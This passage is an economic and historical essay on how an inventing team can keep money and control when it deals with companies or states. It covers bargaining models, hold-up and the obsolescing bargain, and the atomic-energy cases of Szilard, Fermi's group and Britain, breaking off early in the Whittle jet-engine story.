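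The price also depends on how the team runs the bidding. Suppose the team has no income of its own, and the method is worth 100 to the company and 80 to a competitor. If the company is the only buyer, the price is about 50. In one of the survey's models, both buyers hear the team's price and make their offers at the same time, and the price rises to about 80. In another, the team telephones one buyer at a time and can hang up and call the other, and the price stays at about 50. If the method is worth only 40 to the competitor, the price is about 50 under both procedures.

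A counterparty that asks for private, exclusive talks is therefore asking for something valuable. In this example it saves about 30.

The team could also announce that 80 is its final price, but the company can ignore the announcement because the team would rather take 60 than walk away with 20. The economist Thomas Schelling gave many examples of how hard it is to commit oneself to a final offer. The Wright brothers did walk away from several governments, but they went more than two years without a sale.

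### Selling a secret without owning it

So far the company has needed the team's agreement. Suppose instead that the team has no patent and has shown the company the whole method, so the company can use it without paying. Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and inventions*, argued that the team can still make the company pay, because the team could reveal the method to the company's competitor. Their argument answers the disclosure paradox, which seems to leave the team with no income.

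Suppose the method earns 100 for a company that has it alone and 30 each for two companies that share it. A competitor would pay the team up to 30 for the method, and the sale would reduce the company's earnings from 100 to 30. The company can prevent the sale by promising the team about 30, paid only as long as no competitor has the method. If the team sold the secret, it would collect at most 30 and lose the promised 30.

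The company would pay up to 70 to keep its monopoly, but it doesn't have to pay that much, because the competitor cannot offer more than 30. *Policy Implications of Weak Patent Rights* (Anton, Greene and Yao, 2005) accordingly puts the payment in the 1994 model at roughly duopoly profits, which are what one of two competing companies would earn. The threat is therefore weakest when the two companies would compete most intensely. If two companies with the method would cut their prices until neither made a profit, the competitor would pay nothing for it, and the company would have little reason to pay the team.

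The team can also show only part of the method. Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, analyse a seller who reveals part of an idea to two competing buyers and then takes bids for the rest. Suppose each buyer has a 50% chance of developing a product that is worth 100 if only one of them succeeds and nothing if both do. A buyer who learns everything the team knows has a 90% chance.

If the team reveals nothing beforehand, the buyer that gets its help expects 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45, and the other expects 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. Each would bid up to 40 for the team's help if it believed the team. To convince them, the team might reveal enough to raise both buyers' chances to 60%. The winner would then expect 36 and the loser 6, so each would bid at most 30, which is 10 less than if they had believed the team without the disclosure.

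In this 2002 model, how much a seller has to reveal depends on the seller's wealth. A seller with savings can post a bond, which is money the seller loses if the invention earns nothing. The bond shows that the seller believes in the invention, so the seller can reveal less. A seller with a smaller bond has to reveal more and earns less. Inventors who spend all their money on the invention are badly placed to sell it, and may do better by going to market earlier or by finding a venture capitalist before they approach a buyer. Founders can also post a kind of bond by taking a low salary and shares they receive later.

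A patent would give the team something to enforce, but patents are often weak. Anton, Greene and Yao cite a study by Allison and Lemley in which American courts overturned about 46% of the litigated patents whose validity somebody had challenged between 1989 and 1996. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, modelled what an inventor does when a competitor may copy a patented process and risk paying damages:

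- If the cost saving is small, copying is not worth the legal risk, so the inventor patents the process and discloses all of it.
- If the saving is larger, the inventor patents part of it and keeps part secret. The competitor copies what it can see, and the expected damages work like a licence fee.
- If the saving is very large and property rights are weak enough, the inventor relies mainly on secrecy.

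A cut in costs from $1,000 to $10 is about as large as cost savings get, so the team will probably keep the method secret. But if the secret gets out, the team will have no patent to enforce.

### Why the threat is weaker against a state

The threat to tell a competitor works only if the team is free to talk to one. A company can sue over a broken confidentiality agreement, but a government can make disclosure a crime. If the criminal ban leaves the team a one-in-ten chance of completing a sale worth 30, the threat is worth 3, before counting the risk of prison. In addition, a state's most serious competitor is another state, perhaps a hostile one, and few inventors would sell to it even if they could.

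The team could threaten to publish instead, as the physicist Leo Szilard did in 1940 with his work on nuclear chain reactions. Publishing earns nothing, so the threat is believable only if the team would prefer publication to a bad deal. A team that wants control because it thinks the method is dangerous could carry out the threat only by spreading the method, so a counterparty that understands the team's motives will not take the threat very seriously.

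### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

A contract settles the price and the uses that the parties thought of before signing. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that each side may exploit whatever the contract leaves out once the other has made investments it can't recover. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart added that whoever owns the assets controls how they are used in situations the contract doesn't cover.

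Hold-up can prevent a good project from starting. Suppose the team has to spend 60 to rebuild its method for the company's machines. The result will be worth 100 to the two of them together and nothing to anybody else, so the project has a net gain of 40. But if the company reopens the terms after the team has spent the money, the two sides will be dividing 100, and the team can't recover its 60. An equal split would give the team 50, leaving it with a loss of 10, so a team that expects this won't start the project.

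The company can suffer hold-up too, if it rebuilds its products around a method that only the team understands. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described a publisher that depends on one printing company and may keep spare presses to strengthen its bargaining position. The cloud company that treated its AI partnership as a "bridge" to its own model was similarly improving its fallback.

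The obsolescing bargain is a form of hold-up between a company and a host government. Raymond Vernon described it in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, and Eden, Lenway and Schuler summarise it in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. A mining company gets good terms at first because it can choose among several countries and has skills that the host government lacks. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move it. Local people learn the business, and if profits are high, the government starts to think it is getting a poor deal. It then raises taxes, adds conditions or takes the mine.

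The team is in the mining company's position once it has taught its method to the counterparty's engineers.

Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, argue that a country gains, up to a point, by letting a foreign company keep more of the country's resource income, because the company then invests more. As the country develops, it needs the company less, so the share it is willing to give up falls. Both sides can therefore foresee that an agreement that suits them today will look too generous to the company in ten years. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal add that this gives the company an incentive to interfere in the country's politics. A first mover that distrusts its contract with a state could be tempted to do the same.

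The counterparty may sincerely promise not to take advantage of the team later, but it will decide whether to keep that promise when it is stronger. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used this commitment problem to explain why a declining state may fight a rising one, even though a settlement would leave both better off. The rising state cannot guarantee that it will honor a settlement once it is stronger, so the declining state may prefer to fight before it gets weaker.

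The team's bargaining power declines in much the same way once it starts teaching. It can ask for a large payment at signing to make up for money it may lose later, but it can't get control in advance, because nobody can hand over a decision in year one that won't come up until year five.

### When a promise lasts

A calculation shows when a counterparty will keep its promise without a court to force it. Suppose it earns v in each period it complies. If it seizes control, it gets s once, and then w in every later period from running the technology without the first mover. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one.

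Complying forever is worth v + δv + δ²v + …, which adds up to v/(1 − δ). Seizing control is worth s now and w from the next period on, or s + δw/(1 − δ). The counterparty therefore complies if

v/(1 − δ) ≥ s + δw/(1 − δ)

Let v = 10, s = 30 and δ = 0.9. Complying is worth 10/0.1 = 100. If w = 6, seizing control is worth 30 + 54 = 84, so the counterparty keeps its promise. If w = 8, seizing control is worth 30 + 72 = 102, so the counterparty breaks its promise. The two options are worth the same when w is about 7.8.

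At signing, w is low because the counterparty does not understand the method. It rises with every engineer the team trains, while v and s may stay the same. The promise can therefore fail even if neither the counterparty's character nor the contract's wording changes. A careful team would stop teaching before w reached 7.8, although the agreement may well require it to continue.

Impatience has a similar effect. With w = 6, the counterparty complies only if δ is at least 0.83. A minister who expects to lose office next year, or a chief executive facing a cash crisis, may care less about the future than that.

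The team can keep the counterparty complying by giving it more. If w rises to 8, the counterparty complies as long as v is at least 10.2. If w rises to 10, v must be at least 12. Suppose the partnership earns 15 per period in total, so the team's share starts at 5. That share falls to 3 when w reaches 10 and to 0.3 when w reaches 13, so the team can lose most of what it negotiated without anyone breaching the contract.

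Opp (2008), in *Expropriation Risk and Technology*, derives a condition of the same kind for a government that can seize everything a foreign company produces. The company is willing to invest only if the government would run the project much less profitably by itself. In one of the examples, the government weights next year's income at 75% of this year's. The terms then depend on how much of the company's best possible profit the government could earn alone:

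- Below about 44%, the company makes a profit, but a more capable government takes a larger share of it.
- Between about 44% and 51%, the company only breaks even, and it has to cut its investment to keep the government from seizing the output.
- Above about 51%, no promise holds, so the company stays out and the government runs the project itself.

In this model, a government can lose by becoming more capable, because the company stops trusting it. When the government crosses the last threshold, its income drops from about 81% of the best possible profit to the 51% it can make alone. So a counterparty that wants the partnership to last might agree to leave some of the work to the first mover's engineers.

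### What can keep a bargain alive

A first mover can keep improving the technology so that a stolen version goes out of date. Suppose the team releases improvements every year, and a copy without them loses half its earning power annually. A counterparty that seizes control then earns 8 in the first year after the seizure, 4 in the second, and so on. With the earlier figures, this is worth about 13 today. Adding the immediate 30 gives 43, far below the 100 from complying. Opp similarly finds that delaying some of the government's rewards helps deter it from seizing the project, because it would then lose them.

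This defence works only while the first mover stays ahead. It is a poor fit for a technology that speeds up research, since the counterparty could use its copy to develop the next version.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that difficult technology protects its owner. Stephen Kobrin's count of 563 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1979, which Opp cites, shows a higher risk in extraction and utilities than in manufacturing or trade. Bolivia announced plans to expropriate its gas industry but had to abandon them in 2006 for lack of local expertise. Bennett and Sharpe found that the Mexican government's position was strongest when foreign car makers wanted to enter the market. The car makers' bargaining power grew after they built ties with local suppliers and buyers, and the promise of more technology kept the government interested.

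Manufacturers are not always safe from the obsolescing bargain. Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, followed foreign-owned manufacturers in India and found that it took effect over the fifteen years after restrictive legislation. American companies kept a smaller proportion of their original ownership than British and other European ones. According to Eden and colleagues, companies with more advanced technology and larger investments kept more of their ownership.

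Vachani finds that some factors that help in a single negotiation matter less for success over many years. A generous contract at signing is therefore weak evidence that the 40-person team will still have its rights a decade later.

Allies can also make a counterparty lose more by breaking a promise. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott got nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country. Anaconda, another American company, had no domestic alliances and got nothing. The comparison covers only two companies, but it fits the compliance condition, in which anything the counterparty has to pay after a seizure reduces s.

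Other inventors may refuse to deal with a counterparty that has a bad reputation. Opp's model includes a version of this, in which companies in several industries agree to withdraw together if the government seizes any one of them. Reputation is less of a restraint when a single technology is worth more than all the future deals the counterparty might lose. A state that expected a transformative technology to settle its military position for decades might accept the damage to its reputation.

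Courts and treaties can also help by penalizing a breach. If the counterparty in the earlier example expected to pay damages of 15, s would fall from 30 to 15. Seizing control at w = 8 would then be worth 87 instead of 102, so the counterparty would comply. Without a penalty, a written contract may offer little protection. Opp quotes Bernard Mommer, Venezuela's deputy oil minister: "The Government can promise you whatever it wants - it is not binding."

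Investment treaties have made that attitude riskier to act on, because they let a foreign investor take a government to international arbitration. Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, argue that governments can no longer easily renegotiate resource contracts that turn out to be too generous, and so have to get the original terms right. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal agree that treaties can overcome the hold-up problem, but they doubt that poor countries benefit. If a few countries sign to attract investors, the rest may feel they have to follow, and all of them can end up worse off.

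Investment treaties protect foreign investors, so they would not help an American team that made a deal with its own government. Tribunals also usually award money, while the team would most want to regain control of its technology.

Eden and colleagues report that many scholars now consider Vernon's theory outdated, because companies often kept their bargaining power and governments began to compete for investment. Eden and colleagues themselves think companies and governments keep bargaining over taxes, regulations and other policies, whether or not the original bargain decays. This seems a better guide for the team than assuming the bargain will decay or trusting the contract to hold. The team should expect to negotiate again and keep something to offer each time.

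### The trade between money and control

Most of this evidence is about ownership shares, taxes and compensation. Kennecott got most of its money but lost its mines, which would be a failure for a team that wants to restrict how people use its invention. Valuing the whole deal as a single sum hides the difference between receiving money and keeping control.

In the original example, the team gets 60 and the company gets 40. Suppose a veto over military uses is worth 25 to the team and would cost the company 10. Including it raises the deal's total value from 100 to 115. Under Nash's formula, the team now gets 67.5, made up of the veto and 42.5 in money, and the company gets 47.5. The team takes 17.5 less in money in exchange for the veto, and both sides end up 7.5 better off.

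The team gets the money at signing, but whether the veto survives depends on what the company does later. If the veto has only a 40% chance of surviving, it is worth 10 to the team, whose total falls to 52.5. That is less than the 60 the team could have taken by asking for no control.

A veto may also be harder to preserve than a royalty. The counterparty owes a royalty every year, so both sides soon learn whether it will pay. It loses almost nothing by honoring a veto until it badly wants a forbidden use, and by then s may be far higher than it was at signing. In the example with w = 6, the counterparty keeps its promise as long as s is no more than 46, but a war could push s well above that within days.

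## Atomic energy: how scientists and an ally lost control

Between 1939 and 1946, the United States government took control of atomic work that others had started. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had patented a process that reactors would use. Britain had worked out that an atomic bomb was practical. All three dealt with the US government, and by 1948 none of them had any say over how it used the technology.

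None of the three had a working bomb or reactor when the dealings began, so they were first movers only in a loose sense. Their lead was in knowing what could be done, and a first mover can give that away in a single conversation.

### Szilard's secret patent

In 1933, in London after fleeing Nazi Germany, Szilard realized that if one neutron (a particle with no electric charge) could break up an atom and release two more, each of those could break up another atom, and the reaction would grow. He applied for a British patent in the spring of 1934. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he had read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic war and did not want the patent to become public. Under British law, an inventor could keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so he gave it for free to the Admiralty, which kept it secret until 1949.

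This first deal with a state worked, but the Admiralty's promise was easy to keep because nobody knew of an element that would sustain the reaction. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) also notes that parts of the patent were wrong. Szilard gave up on the idea and wrote to withdraw the patent in December 1938. A few weeks later he learned that German chemists had split uranium, and he cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

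In March 1939, Leo Szilard, who had emigrated to New York, and Walter Zinn showed at Columbia University that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. They used a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with a $2,000 loan from a friend. Enrico Fermi, who had also emigrated, got the same result in the same building. Szilard wanted to hide the finding from Germany. Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority, who favored secrecy, until a French team under Frédéric Joliot published the same discovery.

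Szilard still wanted to hold out. He argued that Joliot would have to give in eventually, because the Americans could read his results and he could not read theirs. But the head of the physics department decided to publish, partly because a colleague believed the news had already leaked to Illinois. In fact, Szilard had told one friend there, who had promised to keep it secret.

### The letters to Roosevelt and the threat to publish

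The US Navy listened to Fermi in the spring of 1939 and did nothing. In July it told Szilard that it had almost no way to pay for atomic research. Szilard then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, a banker's adviser named Alexander Sachs delivered it on 11 October. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which met on 21 October.

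Szilard asked this committee for very little. He and his friends had planned to seek only the government's blessing and then raise money from foundations. He had not even decided whether industry or government should develop the idea. A few days earlier he had asked the chemical company Union Carbide to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite, but its research director had declined to risk the stockholders' money. At the meeting, the Army's representative argued at length that morale, not weapons, wins wars, but he agreed to pay for the graphite, and the promised sum came to $6,000. By Szilard's account, nobody asked who would control the results.

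Szilard then heard nothing for months. In February 1940 he went back to Einstein with a plan to write a paper on how to produce a chain reaction with uranium and graphite and send it to the *Physical Review*. He would tell the government that he "would publish my results unless the government asked me not to" and showed that it was willing to act. He sent the paper and asked the journal to delay it. On 7 March Einstein wrote to Sachs that the paper would be published unless somebody stopped it, and Sachs wrote to the president again.

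Szilard's own memoir confirms that he threatened to publish. His biographer William Lanouette says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014) that Szilard and Einstein in effect blackmailed the government. Tillman (2014), *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*, also credits the threat with producing the $6,000 in funding. Szilard's memoir gives that claim less support. The committee had promised the money the previous October. Columbia's head of physics had also interested an admiral in the work, and the committee's chairman was already planning a meeting at the admiral's request. The threat may have sped up a payment that was already promised, but it gave Szilard no new rights.

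The threat was also hard to believe, because Szilard had spent a year urging other physicists to keep quiet. The paper remained unpublished throughout the war.

Lanouette thinks the letter also prompted security checks on the people asking for money. The Army reported that Fermi was a Fascist and that Szilard sympathised with Germany, although both had left Europe because of fascism. The FBI then asked Einstein, who vouched for them. In June 1940 the committee's chairman dissolved its group of scientific advisers. He feared that Congress would investigate if the research failed and foreigners had recommended the spending. Szilard recalled that this stopped the work for six months. In November he joined Columbia's payroll at $4,000 a year, under a new government contract.

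### How the Manhattan Project used patents

In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to control the bomb project through patents as far as possible, according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), which ran the project for the Army. Some research contracts had let contractors keep their inventions and license them to the government. Officials renegotiated these contracts, with effect from their original dates, so that the government decided who owned each invention. By the end of 1946 the patent staff had recorded about 5,600 inventions.

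WVIA (2008), an American public broadcaster, reports that officials worried scientists who owned patents might try to control how people used their inventions, as a first mover in an early deal wants to do. One purpose of the patent rules was to prevent this. Picker (2014) quotes the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, as saying that workers in each allied country had to assign their inventions in the field to their own government. In *Patenting the bomb* (2008), the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that patents now look like an inadequate way to control an atomic weapon, but that they mattered to officials who had no other law for controlling it.

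Szilard encountered this policy on 4 December 1942, two days after Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction in Chicago. An official asked him to file a patent on the chain reaction. He first wanted to know how the government would treat inventions he had made before it began paying him. By then the government was his employer, and secrecy rules kept him from looking for another buyer.

General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, already distrusted Szilard, who objected to the rules that stopped scientists from discussing each other's work and thought scientists should lead the project. In October 1942 Groves had drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an enemy alien. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, stopped this with a telegram. Groves kept Szilard under surveillance for the rest of the war, even after security officers reported finding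 nothing.

The patent dispute ended with a contract dated 1 December 1943, under which Szilard received $15,417.60 (United States Engineer Office, 1944). His employment terms gave the government everything he invented while he worked at the laboratory. In the 1950s he asked for more money, but the Atomic Energy Commission refused to reopen the settlement, which covered his inventions from before November 1940, pointing out that he had negotiated with the War Department over a long period and had his own lawyer.

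### Szilard tries to influence the bomb's use

Szilard's views on using the bomb changed during the war. In January 1944 he urged Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research, to speed up work on the bomb. He thought the public would not make the sacrifices peace required unless it had seen what atomic weapons could do. By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and he had come to fear an arms race with the Soviet Union.

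Szilard obtained another letter from Einstein and an appointment with Eleanor Roosevelt, but President Roosevelt died on 12 April. President Truman's office sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who would soon be Secretary of State. Byrnes told him the project had cost $2 billion and that Congress would want to see results. Byrnes also thought that a display of American power might make Russia easier to deal with. Szilard had rarely been as depressed as he was when he left.

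In July Szilard circulated a petition at the Chicago laboratory. Seventy people signed the final version, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the detailed surrender terms and had refused them. Some would sign only if the petition went through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton. Groves received it on 25 July and kept it for a week. An official in Stimson's department then filed it, and Truman never saw it.

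Szilard had more success after the war, when he could speak in public. The War Department tried to rush an atomic energy bill through the House of Representatives after a single day of hearings. Szilard gave the story to a Chicago newspaper and lobbied members of Congress with another physicist, Edward Condon. The House committee had to reopen its hearings. Congress eventually passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill instead, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy, and it hurt both Fermi's group and Britain.

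### Fermi's patent and the long wait for payment

In 1934 Fermi's group discovered that neutrons cause many more nuclear reactions when slowed by a material such as paraffin wax. In *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay*, Turchetti (2006) traces the history of their patent on the process. The inventors gave the American rights to Gabriello Giannini, a former student of Fermi's, who was to get an equal share of any royalties. He offered the patent to General Electric and Westinghouse and formed a partnership with the Dutch company Philips. The main use of the process at the time was making radioactive materials for medicine.

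The US Patent Office issued patent 2,206,634 on 2 July 1940, so the group, unlike Szilard, had a patent before the bomb project began. The office rejected a second application, on the radioactive substances the process produced, because Fermi had described them in print before filing.

The war made the patent far more valuable but left no way to sell it. After December 1941 Fermi was an enemy alien, and in 1942 his lawyer warned that he could lose the patent unless he registered it with the official in charge of enemy property. The government used the patented process and promised to pay later for patents that predated the project. It acquired new inventions, including 18 based on Fermi's work, for a token dollar each.

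Secrecy also put the inventors in conflict with their agent, Giannini. Their agreement obliged them to tell him about new uses of the patent, but the Espionage Act made it a crime to mention the most important one. Fermi and his colleague Emilio Segrè asked the government's lawyers for written instructions. Giannini could not bargain properly without knowing about that use. Fermi would have accepted about $450,000 in May 1944, but a meeting at the Los Alamos laboratory that July ended without an agreement.

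Giannini realized what the patent was worth after the bombing of Hiroshima. In October 1945 he wrote to Bush. Bush promised compensation and agreed on about $900,000. The inventors' lawyer, Lawrence Bernard, later offered to take as little as $450,000. Captain Robert Lavender, the government's chief patent adviser, replied that they now had "something definite to go on." Six weeks later the Atomic Energy Act gave the matter to a new Atomic Energy Commission.

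The Act cancelled patents on inventions that were useful only for making bomb material or atomic weapons. If an invention also had other uses, the owner kept the patent for those uses only. In both cases the government owed "just compensation". Newman and Miller, in *Patents and Atomic Energy*, argued that inventors lost little of practical value, since the government was the only lawful customer and an older law already let it use a patent without the owner's consent. They may be right about the law, but the inventors depended on the government, their only customer, to decide how much compensation was just.

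The Commission did not publish its rules for claims until June 1948. That October Giannini asked for $1 million plus $100,000 a year until the patent expired, or $1.9 million in all, though Bernard let it be known that $900,000 would do. The Commission's lawyer, Bennett Boskey, answered in 1949 with three main objections:

- The process was not essential to making bomb material.
- The 1947 peace treaty with Italy, and a later agreement, ended patent claims by the inventors who were still Italian citizens.
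- Fermi sat on the Commission's advisory committee, and government employees could not claim against the government.

The inventors could hardly answer the first objection because the evidence was secret. Boskey admitted that claimants worked largely "in the dark" while his office could see everything. The Justice Department then found that Fermi's seat on a committee advising the government invalidated his partners' claims as well as his own, and Congress had to change the law.

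In August 1950 Giannini and Bernard sued for $10 million to attract attention. Fermi was horrified because the newspapers were already hunting for disloyal scientists. One of the inventors, Bruno Pontecorvo, worked at Britain's nuclear laboratory at Harwell and had Communist relatives. The lawsuit put his name in newspapers around the world, and less than a month later he fled to the Soviet Union. Giannini withdrew from the case for a time, and Commission officials advised Segrè to settle for much less.

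The Commission paid $300,000 in the summer of 1953, a third of the sum Bush had agreed to. Each inventor got about $28,000 after tax, except Pontecorvo, whose share the Commission kept. Turchetti thinks the government finally settled because it was about to promote American nuclear technology abroad and did not want a public quarrel over the patent. The Commission compensated only one other group of claimants, the owners of the plutonium patents, and it spent $700,000 on all the patents in dispute.

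### Britain's lead and the American offer

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only a kilogram or so of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Most physicists had assumed it would take tons. Britain set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to study the question. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was practical and that enough material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943.

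Britain gave away its most valuable conclusion by sending the report to Washington before agreeing any terms. The report had a large effect there. Szilard recalled that American secrecy rules had kept the groups at Columbia from combining what they knew, and that the Americans gave the bomb a low priority until their British colleagues explained that it could be built.

In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill took about two months to answer and committed himself to very little. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep the secret. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had earlier, as Professor Lindemann of Oxford, helped Szilard place his patent with the Admiralty. He did not want Britain to depend on another country, even a friendly one, for such a weapon. Britain chose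 to exchange information but keep its own project, Tube Alloys.

Within a year Britain had lost its lead. The United States entered the war in December 1941 and began spending more than Britain could match. On 30 July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" and recommended a merger while Britain still had something to offer. By then the Americans were less interested. Turchetti notes that Bush also discussed a joint patent agreement with the British that year, without result.

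In January 1943 the Americans stopped sharing anything that Britain could not use in the current war. Britain had no large atomic plants, so this rule cut it off from most of the work. The Americans also suspected that Britain wanted the information for its industry after the war, partly because the head of Tube Alloys, Wallace Akers, came from the chemical company ICI.

Churchill complained to Roosevelt for months, and on 19 August 1943 they signed the Quebec Agreement. The two countries agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anybody else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. A joint committee in Washington would oversee the work. In return, Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits, if any, Britain would receive after the war.

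Britain had accepted a weak claim to any money from atomic energy in exchange for a written veto over the use of the bomb, which neither Szilard nor Fermi had. It also sent many of its best atomic scientists to America. Britain was asked for its consent once, in July 1945, and agreed to the bombing of Japan, so nobody knows whether Washington would have accepted a refusal.

A second paper, which the two leaders initialled in September 1944, promised full collaboration after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials at first could not find his copy. British voters removed Churchill in July 1945. Most members of Congress knew nothing of either agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned the sharing of atomic secrets with every foreign country. Support for secrecy was so strong that, as Newman and Miller record, the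 House voted for the death penalty for unauthorised disclosure.

In 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb. In January 1948 it gave up the veto in return for a limited exchange of information. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, which made American leaders keener on scientific help from allies. Because Britain had shown that it could build these weapons without American help, it regained access in July 1958, when Congress relaxed the law and the two countries signed a new agreement that allowed them to share weapon designs.

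### Whether a faster deal would have lasted

If Churchill had accepted Roosevelt's offer in October 1941, Britain would have joined while the Americans still needed its scientists. It could have asked for British engineers in every plant, a share of the uranium, and perhaps a plant in Canada. Instead, it had to plead for access two years later.

But the agreement would probably still have been a private promise between two leaders. Congress could have overridden it just as easily in 1946, when the Americans would have had no more need of British help than they actually did. In terms of the compliance condition, the American government could gain nearly as much from the technology without its partner as with it. An earlier deal would probably have left Britain with more knowledge and a quicker route to its own bomb, without making the veto last much longer.

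A formal treaty might have worked better, because the Senate would have had to approve it and later members of Congress would have known about it. But neither leader could have asked for a public vote on a secret weapon during the war.

| | Szilard | Fermi's group | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at the start | An idea, a secret patent and early measurements | A US patent issued in 1940 | The MAUD report and a team of scientists |
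| Asked for | Secrecy and research money, then a say over the bomb's use | Payment | Shared information and a veto |
| Received | A small grant, a job and $15,417.60 | $300,000, eight years after the war | A written veto and about three years of partial exchange |
| Say over American weapons by 1948 | None | None | None |

A first mover has only a short period when the other side is convinced but still needs help. Szilard came too early to get much, because the committee did not yet believe him. Britain's period lasted less than a year, from the autumn of 1941 to the summer of 1942, and it waited until the Americans were catching up. Fermi's group could not have used such a period even if it had recognised it, because the government could use a patented process first and argue about the price later.

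Secrecy helped the government in every case. It kept Szilard from finding allies for his petition, since many workers on the project did not know they were building a bomb. It prevented Fermi's group from explaining its patent to its own agent and from proving its claim. Secrecy also made the Quebec Agreement with Britain possible, but it left the agreement easy to break, because a promise that Congress had never heard of could not restrain Congress.

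The promises varied in how exact they were, and putting one in writing helped only where somebody could enforce it. Szilard's contract named a sum, which he received, and then prevented him from asking for more. Bush's $900,000 was an understanding that still needed other people's approval. The Quebec Agreement was in writing and quite exact about the veto, but no court could enforce it and it set no penalty for a breach.

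Most of the promises also depended on particular people. Franco Rasetti, one of Fermi's co-inventors, recalled that Bush and Groves were sympathetic to the inventors' claim because they knew what Fermi had done for the project. He described the civilians who replaced them as "extremely unpleasant". After Roosevelt died, his understanding with Churchill existed only on paper. A first mover that negotiates with a state should expect to deal with different officials within a few years, and they may feel no obligation to it.

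### The case for government control

There is a strong argument that the scientists should have lost. American taxpayers had paid $2 billion for the bomb, and the president was accountable to voters, while scientists such as Leo Szilard were not. Byrnes's remark about Congress was partly a political calculation, but it also reflected a duty to account for public money. Some scientists agreed. Edward Teller remembered J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, telling him that scientists had no business getting involved in political pressure of that kind.

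The scientists also disagreed among themselves. A panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence advised the government in June 1945 that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Eighteen months before his petition, Szilard himself had wanted the bomb used in the war. Giving "the scientists" a veto would have meant choosing some of them over others, and there was no election or rule for making that choice.

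The same argument applies to the patents. The physicist Luis Alvarez told Segrè that it was improper to ask for compensation from a country that had taken the inventors in as guests. That was harsh, since the government had used their work for years on a promise of payment. But private owners of a basic reactor patent could have slowed or blocked a technology that the public had largely financed, and Congress had good reason to prevent this.

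The argument is weaker on the bomb's use, because very few elected officials took part in the decision. Congress had not debated it, and Truman never saw the petition. Giving the scientists better access would still have left the final decision with him. The argument also doesn't settle Britain's case, since British voters had an elected government too, and the Quebec Agreement had given it a say. Szilard's later campaign in Congress is easier to defend than a private veto, because he had to persuade representatives who could refuse him.

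The war makes these cases hard to apply elsewhere. It allowed the government to censor scientists, to treat refugees as enemy aliens and to demand their inventions as a condition of work. Many scientists also chose not to bargain because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. A company that invents something in peacetime can usually hire lawyers, talk to several buyers and leave. But some of these problems arose after the war. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act a year after it ended, and Fermi's group spent eight peacetime years trying to collect its money.

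## Jets, rockets, telephones and television: what other first movers kept

Frank Whittle, the British inventor of the jet engine, had several advantages that the atomic scientists lacked. He had his idea in peacetime, applied for a patent at once, and later had a private company backed by investors. But like them, he dealt with a government, and by 1946 he had lost both the company and his say over the engine. The inventors of television, FM radio and the telephone dealt instead with large companies, which they could sue.

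### Whittle's patent and the four-party agreement

Aeroplane engines in 1929 used pistons to turn a propeller. That year Whittle, a 22-year-old pilot in the Royal Air Force (RAF), proposed an engine that would compress air, burn fuel in it and push the aircraft forward with the hot exhaust. The Air Ministry, which ran the RAF, told him that no existing material could stand the heat and stress.

Whittle applied for a patent on 16 January 1930. *Frank Whittle* (Coar, 2002) recounts that the ministry had no official interest in the patent and so did not keep it secret, and from 1932 anybody could read it. Whittle approached four companies without success. In 1935 he decided not to pay the renewal fee and let the patent lapse. He thus gave up the right to charge for the principle of his engine two years before he had an engine that ran.

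That May he heard from a former RAF colleague, Rolf Dudley Williams. Williams and his partner, J.C.B. Tinling, sold coin-operated cigarette machines. They offered to find investors and pay for new patents in return for a quarter of the commercial rights each, and they eventually reached the investment bank O.T. Falk. Because Whittle was a serving officer, the Air Ministry also had to agree. The resulting Four Party Agreement of 1936 set up a company called Power Jets on these terms:

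- Whittle gave 25% of his interest in the venture to the Crown, meaning the British state.
- The company owned his patent rights, but the government kept "Free Crown Use", the right to use the inventions for its own purposes without paying.
- Whittle could act as honorary chief engineer for up to six hours a week, as long as this did not interfere with his duties.

Free Crown Use was probably the most damaging term. The RAF was the most likely customer for a fast new engine, and it would never need a licence from Power Jets, so it could ask any other manufacturer to build the engine.

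### State money and wartime secrecy

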